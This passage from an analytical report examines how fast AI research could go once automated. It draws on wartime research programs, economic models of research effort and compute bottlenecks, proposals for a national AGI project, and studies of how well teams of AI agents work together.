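By 1942 the bomb's designers could rely on about half a century of atomic and nuclear physics. Martin and Halina argue that nobody has a comparable understanding of intelligence, which makes a crash program riskier. If important ideas are missing, copies of good researchers become more valuable, but nobody can schedule when they will find those ideas. However, AI companies have found something closer to a recipe since 2019, because larger models trained with more compute have kept improving. Following that recipe is more like the industrial work of building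 Oak Ridge than the scientific work of discovering fission.

The wartime bomb project had a clearer goal than AI research does. Everyone at the first bomb test knew that it had worked, but researchers don't agree on what would count as general intelligence. This lowers the forecast somewhat, because a million AI researchers are most useful where they can check their own answers. Companies partly avoid the problem by choosing targets they can measure, such as the speed of a training program.

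Open-ended goals also have a large advantage in AI research, because a partly improved AI system can immediately help to develop the next one. None of the wartime programs had a product that could do research, and a half-finished bomb was useless to the people building it. This feedback is the strongest reason to expect AI research to speed up more than the wartime cases suggest.

Fermi's group needed almost two weeks for each of its test piles in 1942, whereas an AI researcher can change a few lines of code and try them on a small model within hours. This difference raises the forecast for the speed of automated research.

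However, the experiments need compute, and more compute needs chips, buildings and electricity. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?*, note that power plants of more than three gigawatts have historically taken about five years to build. Computing clusters can go up faster. The AI company xAI built its Colossus cluster in just over four months, when even 16 months would have been impressive for a similar project. Still, software researchers, whether human or AI, can't do the physical construction. The wartime comparison applies best to this construction, and it lowers the forecast for the speed of automated research.

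The wartime government could not train new physicists in time, so it had to pull experts out of other jobs. A company with one AI system that is good at research could assign thousands of copies of it to a problem on the same day. This raises the forecast for the speed of automated research, although the copies may share blind spots.

Copying also makes talent and organization harder to separate. Most of the people Ord credits with changing the date of the bomb were managers, go-betweens or politicians. If an AI system could manage a project as well as Groves did, its owner could copy that skill too. But Groves also had the army's authority and a top priority rating, which a copy would not get from skill alone.

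AI has attracted more money than the atomic bomb project did. Martin and Halina, who put the bomb's cost at about $30 billion in today's money, had doubted that AI would attract such concentrated funding. Berg and Ho valued the hardware available for AI training in the United States at about $99 billion in mid-2025, and they projected hardware spending of about $230 billion a year.

AI research therefore can't repeat the jump in resources that Groves had. A hundredfold increase on $230 billion a year would be $23 trillion, about three quarters of the American economy. Any government project would start from an industry that is already rich, which limits how much extra money could add.

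These differences make copied researchers more valuable to AI research than they would have been to the bomb program, at least until the company runs short of compute for their experiments. The original argument still holds in a narrower form, which is that copies of brilliant researchers will achieve less than expected if they have too little compute to test their ideas.

### Where the OSRD model fits

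Gross and Sampat think OSRD as a whole is often a better model for modern research than the Manhattan Project. They compare both with research on climate change and COVID-19, but not with AI. The last column of the table below is therefore a judgment, and it covers only a company's research on improving its own AI systems.

| Feature | OSRD | Manhattan Project and Apollo | A company's AI research |
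|---|---|---|---|
| One specific technology as the goal | No | Yes | No |
| Users of the results | Many parts of the military | One government customer | Its own researchers first, then a very wide public |
| Value of coordinating with outside bodies | High | Low | High, but many of them are competitors |
| Users must change how they work | Yes | No | Yes, as staff learn to direct AI systems |
| Large private role in deployment | No | No | Yes |

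AI research, like OSRD, has many goals at once. Its first users work in the same building as the developers, which is a great advantage. It differs from OSRD most in who deploys the results. Gross and Sampat see the large role of private firms as one reason OSRD's methods might not work for climate change.

Urgency is another of their conditions. They define a crisis as a problem whose losses can spiral out of control unless somebody contains it quickly. AI companies are in a hurry to beat each other, which gives them a reason to keep secrets, whereas OSRD could use wartime urgency to persuade firms to share what they knew.

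The wartime lessons apply better to AI research inside a single company. Gross and Sampat argue that coordination is worthwhile when one team can learn from another's successes and failures, or when teams compete for scarce supplies. Both are true of AI research, where experiments compete for the same chips and a report of a failed experiment can save others from repeating it. Gross and Sampat also warn that coordination can do harm when time is short and managers have too much to oversee. That could easily happen if a few hundred people tried to supervise millions of AI researchers.

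Gross and Sampat say that whether to pursue one approach or several should depend on how uncertain the solution is, how urgent the problem is and how much a team learns from each attempt. AI companies can run many small experiments at once, much as OSRD tested thousands of malaria drugs. They can do only a few of the largest training runs, so those need closer teamwork, like that at the radar laboratory.

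The pandemic is a more recent example of plentiful talent with weak coordination. The US government's vaccine program, Operation Warp Speed, copied parts of the Manhattan Project by backing several vaccines at once and paying for factories before the trials had finished. It worked quickly, but Gross and Sampat point out that nobody organized similar efforts for treatments, tests or school safety. Researchers crowded into some questions, neglected others, and produced a flood of papers that no central body sorted. This is an unmeasured impression, but a large number of uncoordinated AI researchers could plausibly fail in the same way.

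### Proposals for a national AI project

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a "Manhattan Project-like program" for artificial general intelligence (AGI) its top recommendation. AGI usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.

In *Situational Awareness* (part IV, "The Project"), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner had already predicted that the US government would be running some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He expected the leading companies to merge more or less "voluntarily", Congress to provide trillions of dollars, and a few hundred core researchers to move to a secure site. He thought the arrangement might look like the Defense Department's relationship with Boeing rather than outright nationalization.

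Aschenbrenner's case is mostly about security rather than speed. He thinks private companies can't protect their models from Chinese spies and that no chief executive should control such a powerful technology. He compares the government's slowness on AI with the Uranium Committee's, and expects a similar sudden change once officials grasp the stakes.

*An AI Manhattan Project Is Not Inevitable* disputes the comparison with the Manhattan Project. It argues that if AGI is "intelligence on tap", which thousands of industries combine with their own equipment and knowledge, a government can protect AGI's military uses without controlling the whole AI industry. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) also argues that nuclear analogies are misguiding AI policy.

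As of December 2026, the leading companies had not merged. The closest thing to a national project is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump ordered in November 2025. It joins 15 federal agencies with companies, universities and the national laboratories, according to the government's website *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*. *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (Stan, 2026) reports that agencies have committed more than $5 billion to it across 278 projects. The mission aims to use AI to speed up science, so it looks more like OSRD than like the project Aschenbrenner predicted.

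#### How much pooling compute could help

Berg and Ho, writing for the research group Epoch AI, estimated the largest training run a national project could manage. They assumed it would spend $244 billion a year for three years, the same share of the economy as the Apollo program at its peak. If 80% of the money went to hardware and the chips ran for 100 days at 40% of capacity, the project could perform about 1.2 × 10²⁹ arithmetic operations. A second estimate, based on the growth of chip sales, gave 3 × 10²⁹.

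Berg and Ho estimated that a training run could reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2027, about 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4 and about two years ahead of the existing trend. The run would need 7.4 gigawatts of electricity, more than New York City uses on average, but they thought the government could get it by taking priority over other users of planned gas plants.

About half of the two-year gain would come simply from putting the companies' chips under one organization. Berg and Ho estimated that this would give the project four to five times as much compute as the largest existing one. The compute used in the largest training runs was growing about fourfold a year, so the time saved is

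years gained = log(increase in compute) / log(yearly growth)

This gives 1.0 years for a fourfold increase and 1.2 years for a fivefold one. The rest of the gain depends on devoting more of the chips to a single run and powering it.

The calculation measures the size of one training run, not the speed of research. Pooling creates no new chips, and while most of them are training one enormous model, few are left for experiments. Berg and Ho also warn that a company has to make time-consuming trial runs before a big increase in scale. Training OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took longer and required far more human effort than expected. The 2027 date now looks out of reach because nobody has started such a project, but the estimated gain of about a year from pooling doesn't depend on that date.

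#### One project or several competitors

Some critics of centralization doubt that a national project would be faster. The speed of AI research depends on thousands of small decisions about whom to hire, which experiments to run, how to find faults in a training run and how to pass knowledge between teams. When several companies compete, the best-run one can pull ahead, but a single project depends on whatever management it happens to have.

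How bad management would have to be to cancel the benefit of pooling compute depends on how much extra compute speeds up research. Suppose five companies with equal compute merge, and research speed rises with the square root of compute. If the merged project were as well run as the best of the five, it would be √5, or about 2.2, times as fast as that company. It would therefore still be faster unless worse management made it less than 45% as effective. If speed rose in proportion to compute, the threshold would be 20%. If extra compute helped only slightly, even mildly worse management would cancel the gain.

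The bomb program shows that such a large loss is possible, because the United States also had a single national project under Briggs, and it made slow progress for more than two years. In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner acknowledges that perhaps the most important unknown is whether the government project would be competent, and that hardly anyone has worked on how to organize it. The security he wants could make the project harder to organize, since he expects researchers to accept extreme vetting, constant monitoring and work in sealed rooms. Secrecy kept German physicists from learning of each other's results.

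A merger would let researchers from rival companies compare results they now hide from each other. It would also leave fewer independent teams to catch one another's mistakes, as the British and Americans had done. The merged project could keep two teams working separately on the same problem, but it would then have to divide the compute it was created to pool.

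## Models of how fast automated research would go

Research speed may grow with the square root of compute, but that is only one guess, and how much a company gains from extra compute depends on the actual relationship. Forecasts of automated research rest on several such guesses. Economists put them into equations, so readers can at least see which number a forecast depends on.

### The research equation

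MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, ask how much more research effort it would take to fit a century of technological progress into a decade. They use a standard equation from the economics of growth:

growth rate of A = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

- A is the level of technology, which economists usually measure by how much an economy produces from given amounts of labor and capital.
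- S is the number of researchers at work, counting AI systems by how many people they could replace.
- α (alpha) is a constant for how productive research is.
- λ (lambda) sets the parallelization penalty, the shortfall when adding researchers raises output by less than their number. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is 3/4, they make it only 1.7 times as fast.
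- β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as technology advances.

MacAskill and Moorhouse set λ to 3/4 and β to 2.4, following work by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues on growth from 1930 to 2015. Bloom and colleagues estimated β from data but assumed the value of λ, because it is hard to tell from history whether research slowed because ideas got harder to find or because researchers duplicated each other's work. When they set λ to 1 instead, they estimated β at 3.1.

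With these values, a hundred times as many researchers would make technology grow about 32 times as fast. If technology then doubled, the same number of researchers would make it grow 5.3 times more slowly, and restoring the old rate would take about nine times as many.

By this calculation, making a century of progress in a decade requires research effort to reach roughly 620 times its original level by the end of the decade. Effort first has to jump 21.5-fold to make growth ten times faster, and then rise by 40% a year to sustain that pace as ideas get harder to find. MacAskill and Moorhouse think such an increase is likely, because even their conservative scenario has AI research effort growing ten-million-fold in the decade after it matches human effort.

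Organization has no symbol of its own in the equation, so it can affect the result only through α and λ. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, attributes the penalty in λ to duplicated work and coordination problems. In the alloy laboratories, the weak researchers would have a low α, because each finds fewer alloys. The silent pairs would have a λ of zero, because extra pairs only find the same four alloys again.

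Neither α nor λ measures organization alone. Talent and equipment also affect α, and talent may account for part of the penalty in λ. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite work by Ekerdt and Wu, who argue that about half of the apparent penalty arises because the most talented people become researchers first, so each expansion brings in weaker ones. A company that copies its best AI researcher would avoid that problem, but it might have a worse one if the copies all think alike. Most forecasts still use this equation or a close variant, which doesn't separate competence from coordination.

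The value of λ matters more as the number of researchers grows. A thousandfold increase speeds up progress 16-fold if λ is 0.4, 178-fold if it is 0.75 and 501-fold if it is 0.9. A company with millions of AI researchers could therefore gain a great deal by organizing them better.

### Adding compute

The equation also omits equipment. In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse split research effort into thinking, with an exponent of 0.7, and physical inputs such as laboratories, with an exponent of 0.3. If the physical inputs stay fixed, making growth ten times faster takes about 80 times as much thinking, rather than 21.5 times as much.

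That calculation quietly assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input, such as researchers, can replace another, such as compute. Economists often combine S researchers and C units of compute into research effort like this, here with equal weights:

effort = (½ × S^ρ + ½ × C^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

When the elasticity, σ, is 1, the formula becomes √S × √C.

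Suppose a company gets 1,000 times more researchers and no more compute. At an elasticity of 1, its research effort rises about 32-fold and can keep rising as long as the company adds researchers. At 0.61, it rises only about 2.9-fold, and even an unlimited number of researchers could not quite triple it, because at any elasticity below 1 the scarce input limits the total. The alloy laboratory with the small furnace is the extreme case, with an elasticity of zero, because its extra researchers have nothing to test their ideas in.

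### Two answers from the same data

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this elasticity at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They looked at how the companies' mix of staff and compute changed as chips became cheaper relative to salaries. If a company responds to cheaper chips by buying far more compute per employee, staff and compute can probably replace each other easily.

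The companies did that, and the estimated elasticity was 2.58. When Whitfill and Wu instead measured compute by the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, the estimate fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

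The two results conflict because a unit of compute got cheaper, but the biggest models grew so fast that the cost of one near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. Companies kept paying for these experiments anyway, which suggests they could not replace them with people. Which result applies depends on how much researchers can learn from small models. Raw compute is the right thing to count if they can learn nearly everything that way, but if they must test ideas near full size, it is better to count large experiments.

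The data can't settle this, because there are only 27 observations, one for each company in each year, and Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute. They assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024, which amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed. Another estimate for OpenAI in the same year is that experiments used about nine times as much compute as final training runs. When Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices differently, their higher estimate dropped from 2.58 to 0.89. They describe this as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 implies a ceiling, though a high one, while 2.58 implies none.

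Other forecasters borrow their figure for how easily one input can replace another. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* uses 0.7 as an example, which is an estimate for workers and machines in American manufacturing. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, uses 0.61, with a range from 0 to 0.83, from an Epoch AI model of automation across the economy. Tadepalli applies this figure to how easily one research task can replace another, not to experiments.

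| Elasticity | Where the value comes from | Effort with 1,000 times more researchers | Effort with unlimited researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Whitfill and Wu, counting large experiments | No gain | No gain |
| 0.61 | Tadepalli, for research tasks | 2.9 times | 3.0 times |
| 0.7 | Epoch AI, from manufacturing | 4.5 times | 5.0 times |
| 1 | MacAskill and Moorhouse's footnote | 32 times | No limit |
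| 2.58 | Whitfill and Wu, counting raw compute | 330 times | No limit |

The effort figures assume equal weights and leave out the parallelization penalty.

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), including Whitfill and Wu themselves, call the Whitfill and Wu findings inconclusive. They suggest that an AI company could give its teams random amounts of staff and compute and compare the results. Using AI systems in place of the extra staff would make this cheaper. The least expensive option would be to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

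### SlowCorp, NormalCorp and AutomatedCorp

Without such an experiment, people can at least check whether their intuitions are consistent. In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland (2025) imagine three AI companies with the same total compute. An H100-year is one Nvidia H100 chip running for a year.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
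| What it stands for | NormalCorp with slower, fewer and less outstanding staff | A future leading AI company | A later company whose AI systems do all of its research |
| Working time | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | All at the median of a leading AI company | Like today's leading companies after rapid hiring | All at the level of the world's 100 best |
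| H100s | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total H100-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

AutomatedCorp's 50 years represent one calendar year in which AI researchers work 50 times as fast as people. The chip counts change only to keep the total compute equal.

Most people would expect SlowCorp to get far less done in its week than NormalCorp does in its year. Greenblatt and Lifland guess that NormalCorp would match SlowCorp's total in a tenth of its year or less. The step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is at least as large as the one from SlowCorp to NormalCorp, so it should also speed up progress at least tenfold, and their best guess is about twentyfold. Anyone who expects AutomatedCorp to be only slightly faster than NormalCorp should explain why the gap between SlowCorp and NormalCorp would not also be small.

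Greenblatt and Lifland chose a 5-fold cut in staff and a 50-fold rise to allow for a parallelization penalty that gets worse as a company grows. They use an exponent of 0.7 for the smaller companies and 0.3 for the larger. Five to the power of 0.7 is 3.1 and fifty to the power of 0.3 is 3.2, so the two changes have effects of about the same size.

Greenblatt and Lifland assume good organization. They assume that the AI researchers are diverse enough that they don't all think alike and miss the best ideas. Part of the 50-fold speed also comes from the AIs' assumed ability to coordinate better than people and share what they know directly. Their estimate of about 20 therefore applies to well-organized copies, and it doesn't measure how much would be lost if the copies worked together badly.

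The guess of 20 also implies that the elasticity is around 1 or higher, or that compute has much less weight than labor. Fifty times the speed and a 3.2-fold gain from having more researchers make about 160 times as much research labor. With equal weights and an elasticity of 1, that raises research effort almost 13-fold, and better researchers could plausibly lift it to 20. With equal weights and an elasticity of 0.61, research effort could not even triple.

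#### Objections and replies

One objection is that companies have already adjusted to the staff and compute they have. A wheat farm grows far less wheat with a hundredth of its usual water, but little more with a hundred times as much. Similarly, losing researchers could hurt a company much more than gaining them would help.

Greenblatt and Lifland doubt that today's companies are at such a balance point. The compute for AI research grew more than ten-million-fold in about twelve years, yet a lack of researchers didn't make it useless. Companies also can't hire much faster or better employees at any price, so they have never been able to balance talent against compute.

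A commenter answered that the field had years to adapt as compute grew, whereas SlowCorp suddenly has 625,000 chips per researcher. If AI research had always been short of people, companies would have automated more of their testing and trained their models in a day. SlowCorp would still lag, but by less, so the example overstates the value of labor, though the commenter had no idea by how much. The objection seems a fair reason to trust the factor of 20 less, but not a reason to expect a factor close to 1.

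Other commenters thought that Greenblatt and Lifland should have counted experiments on near-frontier models, because many ideas that work on small models fail on large ones. Total compute grew ten-million-fold, but the largest models grew too, so the number of near-frontier experiments did not. One commenter doubted that any number of experiments on models the size of GPT-2, an early and barely coherent OpenAI model, would have produced today's reasoning models.

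Greenblatt replied that AutomatedCorp could optimize for a training run a thousandth of the size it might otherwise reach, and then run many experiments near that size. This would set it back by a little over four years of algorithmic progress, which it would recover in about three months if it worked 20 times as fast. Greenblatt also pointed out that old ideas such as the transformer are still useful, which they would not be if nothing learned from small experiments applied to large models. The plan still fails if the smaller models are too weak to show the skills the company wants to study.

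A third worry, about organization, was that a thousand AI research groups might have the same 20 insights 50 times over. For this reason, one commenter thought a 10-fold speedup more likely than a 20-fold one. The reply was that even with a harsh exponent of 0.4 on the number of workers, having 50 times as many would speed research up about fivefold, and the AI researchers are also 50 times as fast. Most of the gain in this example therefore comes from the researchers' speed, which does not create the same duplication.

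### Can better software keep speeding itself up?

An intelligence explosion requires progress to keep accelerating, not just speed up once. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) examines whether this would happen after AI took over all of AI R&D, with no new chips.

Suppose a better algorithm halves the computing power needed to run an AI researcher. A company can then run twice as many on the same chips. If the next doubling of efficiency takes less than twice as much research effort as the last, it arrives sooner and progress accelerates, but if it takes more than twice as much, progress slows down.

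If A in the research equation stands for the efficiency of AI software, progress accelerates when λ is larger than β. The ratio λ/β is the return to research, the number of times efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. MacAskill and Moorhouse's values for the whole economy give a return of 0.31, far below the 1 that acceleration requires, but software seems to improve with much less effort than technology in general.

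Eth and Davidson estimate that AI software doubles in efficiency about every six months, a figure they chose to fall between two trends. The compute needed to train a language model to a given level has halved about every eight months, while the cost of running one has halved about every 3.6 months, partly because of cheaper hardware. They conclude that efficiency is probably growing faster than the research effort behind it, which would put the return on that effort above 1.

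Tadepalli lists their range as 1 to 4 and gives other studies' central estimates as 0.83 for computer chess, 1.26 for image recognition and 1.89 for language models. These small differences determine whether software improvement speeds up or slows down. If λ is 3/4, each doubling of efficiency makes software improve 28% faster than before when the return is 1.89, but 10% slower when it is 0.83.

Eth and Davidson acknowledge that limited compute for experiments and the months it takes to train a new model are obstacles. They reply that better algorithms also reduce the compute needed for experiments and training. This answers the worry about raw compute, but Whitfill and Wu note that an efficiency gain increases the effective compute for experiments and for the largest model by the same factor, so a company can run no more near-frontier experiments than before.

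Epoch AI is more skeptical. It earlier estimated that if researchers were the only input, such an explosion would have about a 50% chance of happening, but it now thinks they are probably not the only input. Of the fields it compared, AI has had both the fastest growth in compute for experiments and the fastest software progress, which suggests that software progress depends on that compute. Using the manufacturing elasticity of 0.7, Epoch AI calculates that an explosion would end before software became ten times as efficient.

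Ord points out that these equations omit the time needed for each cycle of building a better AI system and putting it to work. Growth can't accelerate without limit unless that time shrinks toward zero. If training a new model always takes at least a few weeks, progress could still be very fast, but the acceleration would eventually stop.

Ord also observes that A usually stands for efficiency in these models, so the number of AI workers explodes but their intelligence does not. The models therefore leave out almost all of the benefit of better talent. Ord treats them as something of a lower bound, since a company could also make its AI researchers smarter.

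### The marginal returns to intelligence

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has suggested asking how much being smarter helps with a given task, and what else becomes the limit when intelligence is plentiful. He called this the "marginal returns to intelligence". Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, turns the question into a model with three main quantities:

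1. the share of research tasks that machines can do
2. how productive machines are at those tasks
3. a bottleneck parameter, θ (theta), for how much the weakest tasks hold back the rest

When θ is −1, the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, and research output follows the harmonic mean of the tasks. This is the same average that described how coauthors' citation scores combine.

Machines and other equipment account for about a third of research spending today. Suppose they became infinitely productive at everything they now do, while people still did the rest. At a θ of −1, research would speed up by

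(1 − 1/3)^(−2) = 2.25 times

If AI could do only half of the tasks that machines do, because the rest need things like microscopes and buildings, the speedup would be 1.44 times. Jones gives an example from his own field, economics. A computer can do in a minute a calculation that would take a person a lifetime by hand, but economists' understanding of the economy does not advance millions of times faster.

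The results change greatly when AI takes over tasks that people do now. If AI were infinitely productive, taking over 25% of these tasks would make research 4 times as fast, and taking over 90% would make it 225 times as fast. A tenfold speedup requires AI to take over about half of them, however productive it is. If it takes over 80%, it needs to be only about ten times as productive as today's machines to reach that speedup.

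Jones therefore disagrees with Eth and Davidson less than it seems. Eth and Davidson start from the point where AI does all the research work, and in Jones's model progress could then become extremely fast too. Jones expects large gains in pure mathematics and software design, where nearly all the tasks consist of thinking, and modest ones in drug development and particle physics, where experiments matter more. AI research falls somewhere in between. It produces software, but the software has to be tested on chips, and greater intelligence might not replace those tests.

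The evidence for a θ of −1 is also thin, and comes mainly from Ahmadpoor and Jones's study of coauthors. Jones argues that the same principles apply to machines, but a weak coauthor and a shortage of chips may hold back research in quite different ways.

### Efficiency and capability together

Tadepalli combines the software feedback loop with Jones's idea that AI can do only some of the tasks. He begins by objecting that the standard equation counts researchers as if they were interchangeable. The equation implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models.

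Tadepalli instead separates two kinds of progress, capability and efficiency. Capability is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much work AI gets done on those tasks with a given amount of compute. An explosion happens only if both improve fast enough.

If only efficiency improves, the tasks that humans still do become the bottleneck. At an elasticity of 0.61, unlimited AI labor would raise research output at most sixfold if it covered half of the tasks, and at most about 370-fold if it covered 90% of them. If only capability improves, the company has to spread the same AI workforce over more and more tasks.

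To estimate capability, Tadepalli uses measurements of how long a task AI can complete, made by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. That length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli estimates that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work that only humans could do before. A bit under half of this progress comes from software and the rest from more compute, which an explosion on fixed hardware would not have.

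Even so, capability passes the test easily, with a return of 3.45 when it needs to be above 1. Efficiency barely passes, at 1.07, because AI becomes about 2.5 times as efficient each year while the research workforce grows 2.4-fold. Tadepalli then ran the calculation 200,000 times with different plausible inputs. An explosion occurred in 49% of the runs, and efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80%. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an explosion.

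Estimates of efficiency progress range from about 9% to more than threefold a year. The lowest comes from Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who retrained old AI designs with and without particular improvements. They accounted for a nearly 7,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but only a 2.6-fold gain was independent of scale. If this is right, a company that stopped adding compute would see far slower software progress. Cunningham and colleagues suggest instead that researchers looked for algorithms suited to large scale because they expected compute to keep growing, and might find others if that growth stopped.

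Tadepalli's model leaves out experiments and uses compute only to run AI researchers, which the paper calls a critical limitation. The elasticity accounts for just 2% of the uncertainty in the model's results, but this figure doesn't measure how easily researchers could replace experiments.

Cunningham and colleagues ask how much each gain in AI capability raises research productivity, a question that companies could answer directly. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7. They calculate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point raised research productivity by at least 15%. Their rough estimate of the recent figure is 9%, which relies on a speedup reported by Anthropic's staff that they think is too high. They expect the figure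 to rise, so self-sustaining acceleration remains possible in the near future.

### What wartime research can add

Eth and Davidson disagree mainly about the return to research with those who think ideas get harder to find too quickly for research to keep accelerating. The wartime programs provide little evidence on this question because they lasted only a few years and had no feedback loop of this kind.

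Wartime evidence is more useful on λ, which commenters disputed when they predicted that AI research groups would keep having the same insights. MIT's radar laboratory grew about 200-fold and continued to produce useful devices, while two German reactor groups in the same program failed to share a design. This suggests that a well-run organization can absorb many more people than a badly run one. But nobody measured these groups' output in a way that would give a value for λ, and people who kept secrets from rivals may be a poor guide to how copies of one AI system would work together.

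The bottlenecks that Jones's parameter measures were severe for the atomic bomb, because a perfect design was useless without uranium or plutonium. But an AI company can use a better training method even if everything else stays the same, so bottlenecks would probably be less severe in AI research than they were for the bomb.

Epoch AI and people who expect a software explosion disagree about the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute, or how easily one can replace the other. The history of the atomic bomb supports both sides. More physicists would not have given Britain a uranium plant in 1941. But a few good ideas about centrifuges could have replaced most of the factories at Oak Ridge, which the Americans built because nobody had those ideas in time.

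## How well AI agents work together on research

Forecasting automated research requires guessing how much efficiency a team of AI researchers would lose as it grew. In *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), Imas, Koh and Legg, who all work at Google DeepMind, model this loss separately from the ability of individual members. The workers in their model can be people or AI agents, which are AI models that carry out a task over many steps with tools such as a computer.

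In the model, each worker has two kinds of ability. Competence is skill at particular tasks, such as coding or writing, and is close to what this report calls talent. Coordination is the ability to work well with others. Two people building software can both keep the whole design in mind. Twenty can divide the work more finely, but they spend more time in meetings and lose details whenever one group hands work to another.

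Imas and colleagues put these forces into one formula:

output per member = L × e^(φm/(1+m)) × (1 + m)^(y − 1)

- L is the team's competence.
- m is the number of members.
- y is their average coordination.
- φ (phi) sets how much a team gains by dividing up the work.

When y is below 1, output per member rises at first and then falls. It peaks at a team size of

m* = φ/(1 − y) − 1

Imas and colleagues set φ to 1.75. With a coordination of 0.75, the best size is 1.75/(1 − 0.75) − 1, or 6 members. With a coordination of 0.97, the best size is about 57 members. The last column of the table assumes a competence of 1.

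| Average coordination | Best team size | Output per member at that size |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| 0.75 | 6 | 2.8 |
| 0.9 | 16.5 | 3.9 |
| 0.97 | 57 | 4.9 |
| Above 1 | No limit | Keeps rising with size |

Competence doesn't affect the best team size. Doubling competence doubles what each member produces, but six is still the best size for a team with a coordination of 0.75. When coordination is above 1, a bigger team always produces more per member than a smaller one, and Imas and colleagues call such workers "supercooperative".

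### Why a mixed team can beat better individuals

In the paper's main example, coders score 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and writers score the reverse. A team's competence is the harmonic mean of its average scores at the two tasks, so a weakness at either one lowers it sharply. A coder alone has a competence of only 1.8. A team with equal numbers of coders and writers averages 5 at both tasks, so its competence is 5, even though its members' individual skills are unchanged.

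Suppose an AI system scores 4 at both coding and writing. Tested individually, it outscores each of these people, 4 to 1.8. But its copies all have the same strengths, so a team of them still has a competence of 4 and produces less than the mixed team. If both teams have a coordination of 0.75, six people produce 13.8 units each and six copies produce 11.0 each. If the copies' coordination rose to 0.97, they could work in teams of 57 and produce 19.8 units each without getting better at either task.

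The example also includes coordinators, who score 1 at both tasks but 0.97 at coordination. A coordinator would rank last on a test of individual skill and would produce about 2.3 units working alone. Adding one to a team of six specialists raises the team's total from about 83 to 91 units, a gain of more than three times what the coordinator would produce alone.

Imas and colleagues stress that these are scenarios that follow from their assumptions, not forecasts, and admit that the formula is a little "ad hoc". They designed it for firms that sell goods. Duplication is a bigger problem in research, because a second discovery of the same fact is worth very little, while a second copy of a product is worth as much as the first. The model also treats coordination as a trait of the workers, whereas OSRD got much of its coordination from contracts, liaison officers and shared committee members.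 Still, the model gives experimenters a clear quantity to measure, the change in output as more copies of the same agent join a team.

### What happened when agents joined teams

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), an early study by Mert Cemri and colleagues that Imas and colleagues cite, found that teams of AI agents failed on 41 to 87% of their tasks. The agents pursued conflicting aims, lost information in handovers and checked results badly. But agents in 2025 also often failed when working alone, and these figures come without a failure rate for single agents on the same tasks, so they don't show how many of the failures were due to teamwork.

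Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared teams with single agents in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They tested models from three families on six benchmarks, giving every arrangement the same tools, prompts and computing budget. The agents worked alone or in one of four kinds of team, which ranged from agents that never communicated to agents under a central coordinator. The study covered 260 combinations in all.

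Whether teamwork helped AI agents depended heavily on the task. According to Google Research's *Towards a science of scaling agent systems*, it improved performance by 81% on a test of financial analysis, where one agent could study a company's revenue while another studied its costs. On PlanCraft, a planning test in which each step depends on the ones before, teamwork reduced performance by 70%. Imas and colleagues report that even the best team did 39% worse than a single agent at this kind of planning.

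Agents that worked without coordination also amplified errors by up to 17.2 times, while teams with a central checker passed on fewer of them. Teamwork helped less when a single agent was already good at a task. *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026), a later journal article by the same research team, is named for this finding. If that pattern continues, better models would make teams less useful for any given task but would also let people attempt larger tasks.

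Research includes both steps that can be done in parallel and steps that depend on earlier ones. *Predictable Swarm Scaling* (Chai, 2026) simulates a project as a network of steps, where an agent can start a step only after the steps it builds on are finished. For example, twelve agents can finish a project of twelve one-hour steps in one hour if the steps are independent, but they take twelve hours, the same as one agent, if each step needs the result of the previous one. If six steps form a chain and the other six are independent, two agents finish in six hours, and adding more agents saves no further time.

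Chai scores each simulated team by the share of steps it finishes and by the best single result it finds. A team can do well on one score and poorly on the other. Someone looking for a better way to train AI models needs one excellent method, however many mediocre ones the team tries. If reaching that method takes a long series of improvements, extra agents may explore many side branches without getting there any sooner.

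Teams compare even worse with a single agent when it can use as much computing as the whole team. The Decoder's *Stanford study reveals when teaming up AI agents is worth the compute* describes a test of four models, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, on two benchmarks of multi-step reasoning. The researchers compared one agent with five kinds of team, including chains of agents and agents that debated each other. With the same computing budget, the single agent was almost always best or tied for best.

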